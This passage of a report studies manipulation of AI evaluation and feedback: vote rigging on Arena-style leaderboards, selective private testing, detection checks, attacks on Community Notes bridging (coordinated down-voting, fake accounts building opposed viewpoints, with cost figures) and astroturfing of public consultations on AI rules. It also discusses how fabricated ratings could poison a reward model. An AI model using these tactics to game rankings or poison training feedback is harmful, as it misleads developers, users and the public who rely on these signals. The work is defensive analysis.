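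*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates how many votes and prompts a manipulator would need to raise a model's rank by voting only when that model appears. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first would take 3,127 votes, and the manipulator would have to submit about 206,000 prompts for the model to appear that often. Lower in the ranking, 381 votes would raise a model four places. A simple program could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time, so hiding models' names from voters offers little protection.

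All of these results come from simulations on past votes. Fleisig and colleagues assume in their main results that the manipulator knows which models are answering. Their own method for recognising commercial models was right 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They find that the number of votes needed grows in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so 2% of it would be more than 100,000. Its code and search rankings are closer to the size they tested.

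### Attempts on live systems

Arena's operators helped with *Exploring and Mitigating*, which reports that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous forum user claims to have manipulated it with automated votes and won thousands of dollars by betting on the result. The operators replied that their defences can discard such votes without the attacker noticing, so it is unclear whether the attempt worked. The best-documented suspicious ratings in an AI channel are still those in the blockchain registry of AI agents, where accounts cost almost nothing.

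Bettors have a financial motive to manipulate AI rankings. On the betting site Polymarket, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, which is settled by Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern time on December 31. Castle, a company that sells bot detection, compares this to a bet on whether a singer would top Spotify's US chart in June 2026. Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song from first place to fourth, but the bet had already settled on the original chart. Nobody has shown that a bettor paid for the streams. An operator that detects a campaign after the deadline is too late to keep it from affecting the bet.

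### The dispute over private testing

A provider can also gain rank when every voter is honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some providers test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers recommend that Arena publish every score and limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time.

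Arena replied that all providers may test several versions of a model. If a provider tests more than ten at once, Arena will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. Arena had also said that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases. Simon Willison, a software developer, objected in a blog post that this does not address the main complaint, that a provider can release whichever version scores highest.

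The two sides also disagree about how much picking the best-scoring version raises a model's rating. An unsigned rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputes a simulated gain of 100 points from picking among 20 versions. On Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of battles. The rebuttal reports negligible differences among 50 identical versions.

A rough calculation supports the rebuttal when the versions are identical. If 20 identical versions each get 2,000 votes against equally strong opponents, luck puts the top scorer about 15 points above its real strength, which corresponds to winning 52% of battles instead of 50%. Fresh votes then remove that advantage. But providers have little reason to test identical versions. If the versions differ, picking the best can gain much more, and fresh votes won't remove a gain that comes from suiting Arena's voters especially well.

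### What the defences achieve

Arena uses bot detection and limits on how much each user can do, and in 2025 it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. Given the fake-account prices cited earlier, a daily limit is probably weak against a patient attacker. If each account may submit 20 prompts a day, 344 accounts can submit about 206,000 prompts in a month. At $85 per thousand accounts, those 344 would cost less than $30.

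Refusing repeated prompts looks like a stronger defence. *Exploring and Mitigating* estimates that an attacker would then have to spend about $2.20 per prompt learning to recognise the answers, which comes to about $450,000 for the same campaign. But Min and colleagues found that their program still recognised models well enough on prompts it had not seen before, so the real cost could be far lower.

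Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for an underdog whenever its opponent had at least a 70% chance of winning. With this filter, rigging gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten. But the filter also discards honest votes for the underdog, so the favourite appears to win every new battle in those pairings.

Changing the voting rule helps against some attacks. Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by stronger models, which reduced the largest rise due to nomination from 15 places to 8. But the average model's largest possible rise grew slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

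*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares ranking rules under a different attack, in which a developer trains a model on the test questions. It treats each test as a voter and counts how many tests the developer must cheat on to reach first place. With 24 tests and 4,507 models, the developer of a typical model had to cheat on 22 tests if the ranking used average win rates, 13 if it used average scores and 12 if it used median scores.

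Ranking models by average win rate best resists cheating on tests because cheating can raise a score a lot but a win rate only to 100%. Suppose that, across 24 tests, the leader averages 70% and beats 95% of models, while the cheat's model averages 40% and beats half of them. Perfect scores on 12 tests lift the cheat's average score to 70%, but it takes 22 to lift the average win rate to 95%. When no models tie, however, average win rate gives the same ranking as the Borda count, which rewards false votes, so a designer has to decide which attack is more likely.

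### Establishing a baseline

Since no defence keeps every campaign out, an operator also needs to look for campaigns in the votes it has accepted. Six checks are useful. Those that cost more or intrude on privacy should wait until only a few accounts are under suspicion.

The operator first records how often each model normally beats each of the others, how many votes normally arrive per hour and which languages people normally use. *Exploring and Mitigating* uses such records to test each voter. The operator calculates how probable the voter's choices would be for a normal user, simulates many normal users, and flags the voter if fewer than 1% of the simulated users make choices that are as improbable. For example, if a model usually wins 40% of its battles, the chance that a normal user would vote for it in at least 18 of 20 battles is about 1 in 200,000.

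The test assumes that honest users mostly like the same models, so its false alarms are honest people with unusual taste. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 1,000 of 100,000 honest voters. If there were also 100 campaigners and the test caught them all, only about one flagged account in eleven would belong to a campaigner.

The test misses campaigners who copy the public ranking whenever their favourite isn't involved. The operator can expose them by publishing slightly wrong scores and checking who repeats the errors, but these scores also mislead honest readers.

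### Timing

Next, the operator looks for bursts of votes. If a model normally gets 20 votes an hour and the votes arrive independently, an hour with 40 or more should occur by chance about once in two years.

Genuine votes often don't arrive independently, and false alarms typically come from a product launch, a news story or a link on a popular forum. Comparing vote counts across models helps identify some of these false alarms, since general publicity for the site brings more votes on all models. A crowd of sincere fans is harder to tell apart from a coordinated campaign, because it can also raise both the number of votes on one model and its win rate.

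Slow campaigns cause no burst of votes. If 300 accounts cast 3,000 votes over 30 days, each account votes once every three days on average. The operator should therefore check votes more closely before known deadlines, such as the date a bet settles, and mark large changes in rank as provisional until it finishes checking.

### Similarity of votes

Accounts that follow a common plan tend to push results in the same direction. Fleisig and colleagues suggest looking for voters whose every vote helps the same model, since honest votes should sometimes help it and sometimes hurt it. If each outcome is equally likely, an honest voter's 20 votes would all help the model about once in a million times. But 100,000 voters and 55 models make 5.5 million voter-model pairs to check, so about five would look suspicious by chance. Finding 50 such accounts that all help one model is much stronger evidence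 of coordination.

Colleagues, fans of one company and speakers of the same language can form clusters too. Campaigners can also hide by voting normally some of the time. In a test by Min and colleagues, attackers who cast about 20% of their votes normally reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of their gain in rank.

The prompts need the same check, because someone can promote a model by asking only certain kinds of question. A sudden rise in Croatian prompts may be a campaign or simply new users in Croatia. If the operator gives each language a fixed share of the total weight, it doesn't have to decide which. Fleisig and colleagues propose equal shares, but then a language with 50 votes would count as much as one with 50,000 and would be very easy to manipulate. Shares based on how many people use each language would be safer.

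### Agreement with known-good items

The operator can test suspected accounts with pairs in which one answer is clearly better. A careless voter should make mistakes whichever models are involved, while a campaigner should mainly make them when the favoured model gave the worse answer. An account that picks the better answer in nine of ten other test pairs, but in only two of ten where the favoured model's answer is clearly worse, deserves a closer look.

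A test of voters' judgment can wrongly flag honest voters who judge by other standards. Surge AI, a company that sells human labelling, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It attributes this to voters who prefer confident, heavily formatted answers to correct ones. The company has an interest in making amateur votes look bad, but many ordinary users would probably fail a test based on its staff's judgment. The operator should therefore test voters on pairs of answers where nearly all ordinary voters agree, though such pairs may not exist for matters of taste.

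### Account history

The operator can check when the accounts still under suspicion were opened, whether they share devices or networks, and whether they do anything except vote. Twenty accounts that were opened in the same hour and never used to chat are much more suspicious than twenty that belong to long-standing customers.

Honest users may also share a network, as students in one dormitory do, and a launch brings in many new users who vote a few times and leave. Old accounts aren't proof of honesty either, because attackers can keep a stock of them and give them a normal-looking history, as Castle points out. Collecting this information may also change who takes part, since people may use a site differently once they have to log in.

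### Re-running the ranking without the suspects

Finally, the operator removes the suspected group's votes and refits the scores. A changed ranking alone is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes swapped Chatbot Arena's top two models. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* gives the total as 57,477 votes. The two votes were unusual, but nothing suggests that anyone cast them dishonestly.

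The operator therefore needs a comparison, and can get one by removing random sets of votes as large as the suspects' set. When Fleisig and colleagues measured how much a family of models affects the other models' ranks, they also removed an equal number of random battles, which explained part of the change in ranks but not all of it. If removing 300 suspect votes lowers a model by four places, and only 8 of 1,000 random removals lower it that far, the group had an unusual effect.

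Removing a suspected group of voters can have an unusual effect on the result even when nobody cheated, if the operator picked them for how they voted. Suppose 100 honest people each vote ten times between A and B by tossing a coin. About five of them will back A at least eight times, and removing those five lowers A's share from 50% to about 48%. This change only measures the group's influence on the result. It would be evidence of a campaign only if the operator had picked the group on other grounds, such as timing or shared devices.

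For a deployed assistant, the operator can compare two small copies of the model, as described earlier, one of them trained without any of the group's ratings. If the copies behave alike, the operator can leave the ratings in and keep watching the accounts. If they differ, it can hold the ratings back while it asks the account holders to verify themselves. Some may turn out to be real people who organised openly and believe what they reported. They are advocates, and the operator has reason to hear them.

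## Ranking by agreement across opposed groups

Campaigners and sincere fans can both fill a channel with one-sided support, and an operator often can't tell them apart. Bridging makes the difference matter less because it ranks items by how strongly people who usually disagree both approve of them, so a large following on one side isn't enough to win.

Suppose 1,000 people judge two answers about gun control. Of these, 800 are on side P and 200 are on side Q.

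| | Approval on side P | Approval on side Q | People who approve | Approval on the less pleased side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 90% | 10% | 740 | 10% |
| Answer 2 | 60% | 60% | 600 | 60% |

Counting votes selects answer 1, and ranking by the less pleased side selects answer 2.

Now someone opens 300 fake accounts that pose as members of Q, approve of answer 1 and reject answer 2. Side Q appears to have 500 members, of whom 64% approve of answer 1 and 24% of answer 2, so answer 1 wins under both rules. Only 101 fake accounts were needed. That number depends on the size of Q, not the size of the crowd. If only 20 of the 1,000 people were on side Q, 11 would be enough. Bridging stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also gives people a reason to impersonate the small group, which takes few fake accounts.

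Real members of a side can gain by misreporting too. Suppose a third answer pleases 50% of P and 90% of Q. Answer 2 beats it because 60% of its less pleased side approve, compared with 50% for the third answer. If 21 members of Q who like both answers withhold their approval from answer 2, its support in Q falls to 49.5% and the third answer wins. Bridging is therefore not strategyproof. It gives each side something close to a veto, and a reason to use it on answers that side finds acceptable.

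### How Community Notes scores a note

The best-documented bridging system is Community Notes, which adds user-written context to posts on X. Contributors propose notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature that the company uses on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead of outside fact-checkers.

X has no list of who belongs to which side, so the algorithm infers it from past ratings. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula at its core:

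predicted rating = general level + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together so that its predictions closely match the actual ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on quality is five times as heavy as the one on viewpoints, so the algorithm attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. Each viewpoint is a single number between about −1 and 1, which usually corresponds to political orientation. A note can appear publicly once its quality passes a threshold, typically 0.40. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) add a second condition in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, that the note's viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

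If each rater's viewpoint and leniency are held fixed, fitting a note amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, plotted against the raters' viewpoints. The note's quality score is the height of the line at a neutral viewpoint, minus the general level and the raters' leniency. Suppose 100 equally lenient raters judge two notes. Ninety have a viewpoint of 0.8 and ten have a viewpoint of −0.8. All ninety rate the first note helpful and all ten rate it not helpful, while 80% of each group rate the second note helpful. With a general level of 0.17 and the published penalties, the first note scores 0.27 and stays hidden, although 90% of its ratings were favourable. The second scores 0.45 and appears.

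Of the 1.85 million notes in the data Selvam and colleagues used, which run to January 2025, about 8% had the status that makes them public, 4% had been judged unhelpful, and the other 88% still needed more ratings.

### Voting notes down

An attacker who wants to keep a note hidden only has to prevent agreement. To measure how many raters that takes, Truong and colleagues ran X's open code on simulated data with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They knew each simulated note's real quality, so they could count the helpful notes that the algorithm failed to publish.

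Some simulated raters coordinated to give bad ratings only to helpful notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of all raters, none of the notes they targeted appeared, and other notes were unaffected. Raters who marked down every helpful note, whichever side it favoured, broke the system when they made up only about 12%. The algorithm normally discards raters who disagree too often with its final verdicts, but above that level the bad raters changed the verdicts, so they were no longer filtered out as outliers.

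These thresholds assume that honest raters are not polarised and don't favour notes from their own side. When Truong and colleagues dropped those assumptions, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. An attacker probably wouldn't need 5% or 20% of everyone who rates notes on X, because attackers can choose which notes to rate. The simulated notes averaged 92 ratings each, so 20% is about 18 ratings on an average note.

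The algorithm also hid many helpful notes without any attack. It missed roughly 30–40% of them in the mildest of the large simulations and more than 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. In a small test where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3%, so sparse data seem to explain much of the failure. The simulated raters followed the algorithm's assumptions, including that viewpoints vary along a single dimension, and real raters may be harder to model.

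Organised down-voting already happens. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the owner of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers asked them to rate one note as unhelpful. The note had earned public status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Researchers found at least twenty other such appeals on this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the loss of status, because a public note also attracts new honest ratings.

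A few very active raters can affect the results without coordinating. In *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed 184 million ratings and found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of them. The most active raters were also the most partisan. When the researchers removed the ten most active raters and reran the algorithm, 4,587 of 152,565 public notes (3%) lost their public status. They didn't compare this with removing the same number of ratings at random, so part of the change may come from having less data.

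### Fabricating agreement

Getting a bad note shown seems harder, because support from only one side doesn't help it. Selvam and colleagues show that an attacker can get around this with a two-phase attack that involves building accounts that seem to disagree with each other.

1. Each account rates existing notes as a person with a chosen viewpoint would. X publishes its code and its rating data, with a delay of 48 hours, so the attacker can train a small model to predict a note's quality and viewpoint from its text. In a simulation, 100 accounts each rated 100 notes this way and ended up with viewpoints spread from −0.4 to 0.4.
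2. The accounts, which the algorithm now treats as people with different views, all rate the target note helpful.

In the example above, nine such accounts with a viewpoint of −0.4 would raise the first note's quality from 0.27 to 0.41, and it would appear. Nine are enough because only ten honest raters on that side had judged the note. As with the fake members of Q, the number of accounts the attack needs depends on the size of the smaller side.

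Selvam and colleagues calculated how many real notes, all less than two weeks old, an attacker could push over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. The number depends on how extreme the fake viewpoints can be.

| Notes with a quality below | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (judged unhelpful) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (the bottom quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
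| 0.24 (the bottom half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The attack thus works mainly on mediocre notes that have some real support.

They put the cost at $30.50 per note, which covers ten phone plans at $3 a month and ten ratings at 5 cents each in labour. This leaves out the first phase, in which the ten accounts acquire their viewpoints by submitting 1,000 ratings. At the same rate, those would cost another $50 unless the attacker automates them. X also requires raters' accounts to be at least six months old, according to Nudo and colleagues, so an attacker has to plan ahead or buy old accounts.

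An "unhelpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. Suppose five raters at −0.5 and five at −0.4 all rate a note helpful. The algorithm attributes much of this support to their shared viewpoint, and the note scores just under 0.40. Then a rater at −1 marks it unhelpful. If the note's viewpoint explained its support, that rater should have liked it most, so the algorithm now attributes more of the support to quality, and the score rises to 0.63. X's other rules would still hide this note because nobody on the opposite side has rated it helpful.

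### The safeguards on X

X has several defences around the core formula:

- It looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way. It can drop their ratings or check how much a note's score changes without them.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. A note that then falls too low has to collect more ratings.
- It requires at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.
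- It recalculates scores using only ratings that it asked contributors for. If this score differs too much from the full one, the note doesn't appear.

The minimum of four ratings per side barely affects the attack, which supplies ratings from both sides by design. The first two defences matter more as attackers reuse their accounts, since each new target adds to the pattern. The last defence, which came out of the work on *Gaming Consensus*, stops attackers from choosing which notes their accounts rate. If X asked 1% of raters about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts, raising the estimated cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. That figure comes from the cost model, not from observed attacks. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, which runs it.

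Most of these checks make it harder to fake agreement, but they can only keep a note hidden, which is already the aim of a campaign like the one on Telegram. The main defence against down-voting is to discard coordinated ratings, which is harder when thousands of real subscribers each rate one note. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%. This signal depends on the system's guess about which side each note favours, and bad raters distort that guess too.

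The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, is more cautious. It advises Meta not to introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and to initially exclude countries with a history of large disinformation networks.

### Training AI on cross-group approval

A developer could use the same score to train a language model. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of RLHF called reinforcement learning from community feedback. Its reward model predicts how several types of user would each rate a note, and the note's score is the quality term those ratings would produce.

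Language models can write notes that win agreement across opposed groups. X lets AI programs propose notes, but people still rate them. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts over seven months, 7.4% of all notes. Of the AI notes, 18.0% became public, more than double the rate for notes written by people. This suggests that a model can learn what people on both sides will accept, though the AI accounts may have picked easier posts, so the higher rate doesn't show that they write better.

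The approach would carry the weaknesses of Community Notes into training, where they could do more harm. A fabricated consensus on X changes one note, but in training the same ratings would teach the reward model what one side supposedly likes, and the model would apply that to subjects nobody had voted on. The work on planting claims through user feedback suggests that a small amount of feedback might be enough.

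Bridging could also help choose a model's rules. A developer could ask people to propose statements, such as "The assistant should give the main arguments on both sides of a political question", and have others rate them. A language model could draft compromises from the proposals that came closest to winning support from both sides, and the developer would keep the compromises that both sides support. A rule affects more of the model's responses than a single rating does, so attackers would have more reason to pay for fake accounts. A consultation can prevent much of this by asking a random sample of verified people to do the rating.

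### Bland answers and silence

A rule that rewards agreement may favour answers that nobody minds over answers that are useful. Suppose that, in the opening example, a specific answer pleases 75% of side P and 55% of side Q, and a vague one pleases 58% of each. The specific answer pleases 710 people and the vague one 580, but ranking answers by their approval on the less pleased side selects the vague one, 58% to 55%. Li and colleagues expect a model trained only on predicted agreement to end up with a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest also rewarding notes that take a new approach.

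Another remedy is to use bridging as a minimum standard. If the developer requires 50% approval on each side and then counts votes, the specific answer wins and answer 1, which only 10% of Q liked, is still excluded.

Evidence from AI answers suggests that agreement usually requires only a modest sacrifice. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues. They consider answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, then choose the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides. If both sides approve of one of these answers equally, ranking by the less pleased side's approval would select the same answer.

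| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Approval runs from 0 to 1. On average, each side's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than its approval of an answer that argued its own case. Participants strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 7% of the models' default answers. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Some participants complained of false balance, including one who thought the case for school vouchers had no merit and shouldn't appear. The study measured reactions to a single reading of each answer, and the models had not been trained to maximise approval. Heavy training for approval could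 produce text that wins it without deserving it. Li and colleagues warn of polished notes that raters find helpful but that are wrong.

Raters can also fail to agree on something that is clearly true. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour about vote counts. Raters reached no consensus on a correction, even though county records contradicted the rumour and a federal prosecutor had looked into it and found nothing. The company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it checked about the 2026 US midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) objects more generally that such systems treat facts as open to negotiation.

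The usual reply is that a correction both sides endorse persuades more people than one from an authority half of them distrust. That may justify leaving a post without a note, but an AI assistant still has to answer its user. A developer therefore needs a separate standard for questions of fact, and can keep bridging for questions where people disagree about values. Stray and colleagues included only policy questions of that kind.

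### Which divisions count

Bridging protects only the groups that the system compares. Suppose 60% of students on the political left and 60% on the right want the admissions chatbot to leave out the Pell Grant, and the other 40% on each side are the poorer students who need it. A system that compares left with right finds 60% support on both sides and treats the omission as common ground. If it compared richer students with poorer ones, it would find that only the richer students approved. An answer that mentioned the grant in a single line might then rank first.

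Community Notes measures only one dimension of disagreement and can miss others. In data from Stray and colleagues, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main left–right division. Adding dimensions could help, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might then reward agreement between groups that differ in their taste for humour or writing style. A note could please both groups and still be completely one-sided politically.

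Stray and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the sides separately for each issue. They ask everyone a standard survey question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and compare the approval of those who answer yes with that of those who answer no. This works well in a study, where participants gain nothing by misstating their position. In a live channel, an attacker could join the other side by giving one false answer, whereas on X an account has to build up a history of ratings first. Whoever writes the survey question also decides which disagreement defines the sides.

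Measuring more divisions makes impersonation easier as well, because each new division splits people into smaller groups, which take fewer fake accounts to swing.

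## Running a public consultation on how an AI should behave

AI developers have consulted the public on their models' rules by recruiting panels of about 1,000 people and by inviting anyone to comment. No public report describes a campaign capturing one of the panels, but government agencies have found that campaigns can easily flood an open call for comments.

### The consultations so far

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, ran a consultation for OpenAI. According to the project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 demographically representative Americans proposed and ranked priorities for making AI safe. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them, but did not commit to adopting them.

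The next project used the public's answers directly in training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same nonprofit and Anthropic recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, matching the population on age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants voted on each other's statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

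The researchers chose among the statements using a form of bridging. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution (its list of principles for the model). The lowest score among the chosen statements was 0.723.

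A few tactical votes could have changed the list. If the votes fell evenly across the 275 statements, each got about 140, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. A statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. If five of its 45 supporters in the smaller group falsely disagree, support there drops to 80%, the score to 0.72, and the statement misses the list. The main protection was that a survey company picked the voters, and strangers can't easily plan together.

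About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. A model trained on it showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did as well on language and maths. That model was an experiment, and Anthropic's commercial models changed much less. The model card for Claude 3 (2024) mentions one added principle from this research, on disability rights.

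OpenAI recruited its 2025 panel from 19 countries, with about a third of the participants in the United States, and all of them had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts, without commenting on the Model Spec itself. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Some of that agreement may come from the model's training, which included data on human preferences. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

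Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, gives the details. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content about any politician or party for a broad audience. It held back two proposals that had considerable support, one to allow erotica for consenting adults and one to allow political content tailored to individuals. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected their views.

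The Decoder reported that OpenAI also held an open call, giving the general public two weeks to comment on the Model Spec when it released the document. In a later post, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in public feedback, including collective alignment, its name for the panel research.

### How campaigns flood open calls

Astroturfing is an organised campaign made to look like the spontaneous views of independent people. The largest documented case dates from 2017, when the US telecoms regulator asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York state investigators found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments the regulator received were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

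An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated over 8.5 million fake comments opposing net neutrality rules, or about 49 cents each. The marketing companies it hired copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that those people had agreed to take part. One company used data stolen in a breach. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments supporting the rules, and an unidentified group submitted another 1.6 million. In total, about 9.3 million fake comments supported the rules and 8.5 million opposed them, so counting all the comments would have revealed little about the views of the roughly 4 million genuine commenters.

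According to its internal documents, the industry campaign wanted to give the regulator's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

Copied letters are easy to spot, but AI can word each one differently. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency's agenda items usually draw fewer than ten comments, but it had received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. The title of GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, overstates the evidence. Nobody has established what AI did in the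 campaign, and CiviClick did not answer questions about it.

The agency tried to check the emails by contacting about 175 senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Five replied, and three of them said they had sent nothing. With only five replies, the share of unauthorised emails could be from about 15% to 95%, even if the people who replied were typical. The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any such measure in court.

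A campaign doesn't need thousands of letters if few other people write. In the San Francisco Bay Area, regulators' staff recommended delaying a similar rule by a year after dozens of emails raised concerns about its cost. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that at least 85 of these came from a software company that uses AI and was paid by a business group, the Bay Area Council. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 during the same quarter. The council did not say what the money was for.

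California responded with a law, signed by the governor on September 30, 2026, that forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI to help with their own comments if they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would. The ban wouldn't cover someone who copied names into form letters without AI, as happened in 2017. It also protects only government agencies, so an AI company has to write similar terms into its own consultation.

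### Choices that help or hinder a campaign

Choosing participants at random is the most effective way to prevent astroturfing. CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people to get its 20,000 messages. The region has more than 17 million residents, according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules*. A random panel of 1,000 residents would have included about 30 of the people contacted and perhaps one who had sent a message.

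Random selection also stops honest groups, such as an association of blind users, from bringing their members onto the panel. The panel may then include only a handful of blind people, although they know things about screen-reading software that other participants don't. A developer can still hear from them by taking proposals from everyone and having a random panel vote on them. A proposal submitted twenty thousand times then appears on the ballot only once. This works only if the panel is truly random. If a survey company assembles it from volunteers, anyone can sign up hoping to be picked.

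A developer that takes open comments must decide whether to count them or weigh their arguments. The 2017 campaign paid for volume, which is worth buying only if numbers impress officials. If officials weigh arguments, a thousand copies add nothing to the original, and organisers do better to find stronger reasons. But a large honest group then cannot show its size. Weighing arguments also gives power to whoever reads them. For example, Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because their model had no way to do so, although a participant might have wanted Anthropic to add that ability. Organisers can also use up the readers' time by having AI write thousands of letters that each make a slightly different point.

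Verification, like proof-of-personhood systems, makes fake participants harder to create, but it can also keep real people away. Planning experts suggest asking for a ZIP code or for the person's stake in the issue. That would not have stopped the marketing companies in 2017, because they already had the addresses. A more effective check would be to email or text each named person and count the comment only once they confirm it, although a campaigner who controls the email account or phone number could still confirm fake comments. Some honest participants, such as an employee commenting on their own company's model, will refuse to give their names. The developer can check who they are and store the comment without the name, but this works only if participants trust it to do so.

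Disclosure lets the developer keep comments in the record while showing readers who was behind them. The form can ask whether anyone requested the comment, wrote part of it or paid for it. Members of a club lose nothing by naming the club. A front group can still hide its backers behind a neutral name, so the developer should also ask organisations for their main funders. The developer can exempt small donors, who might face harassment if named.

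Finally, the developer can publish the data. Huang and colleagues released their participants' anonymised statements and votes, and OpenAI released the data from its panel, so outsiders can rerun the analysis and look for suspicious blocs. Public records requests helped expose the Los Angeles campaign. Publishing after voting closes is safer, because running totals would show campaigners how many more votes they need. The developer can also let people check privately whether a comment was submitted in their name. If the data include rejected proposals and the reasons for rejecting them, honest organisers can see whether anyone considered theirs.

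### What honesty requires

These choices make campaigns harder to run, but which campaigns are wrong depends partly on what the developer wants from participants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labelers can have, and what counts as an honest report depends on the role.

| Role | What the developer wants | An honest report |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Its own judgment, applied to more cases than it has time for | The answer the developer would give, even if the labeler disagrees |
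| Evidence | Information about facts or about people's preferences | What the participant really believes or prefers |
| Authority | A decision that binds it | A choice that the participant makes as a representative of the public |

Coyne places InstructGPT's labelers in the first role, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. A labeler who disliked formal answers but chose them because the guidelines called for them was reporting honestly, while one who followed their own taste was not doing the job. Many instructions leave the role unclear. If asked only whether an answer is harmful, some labelers will apply company policy, others their own judgment, and others what they think most people believe.

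According to Coyne, participants have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. People who answer an open call can therefore supply evidence but can't decide for everyone else. Coyne thinks Collective Constitutional AI probably mixed authority with evidence. OpenAI's panel looks more like a source of evidence, since internal reviewers could set its views aside. Coyne also warns developers who kept the decision themselves against claiming that the public made it, because this seems to shift responsibility for harm onto people who had little control.

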